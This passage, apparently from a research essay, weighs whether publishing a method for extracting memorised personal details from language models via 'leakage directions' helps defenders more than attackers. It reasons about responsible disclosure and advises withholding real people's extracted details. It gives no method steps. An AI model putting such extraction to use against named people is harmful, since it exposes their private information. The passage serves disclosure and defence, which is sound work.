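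Publishing the leakage directions seems to favour defenders slightly. Developers learn that a test using prompts alone can miss personal details their model has memorised, and they can remove such details from the training data before the next release. Attackers gain a small, unreliable improvement on what they could already do. It was reasonable to publish the method without promoting ready-made code. A researcher who finds real people's details in a widely used model should not publish them, because they would help attackers far more than they would help anyone repeat the experiment.

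This second verdict is less certain because it relies on experiments with fairly small models and old emails. It would reverse if someone found a way to extract a named person's details from a popular open-weight model. The attacker would no longer need to sort real details from invented ones across thousands of strangers, and a person whose address was exposed could do little except move.
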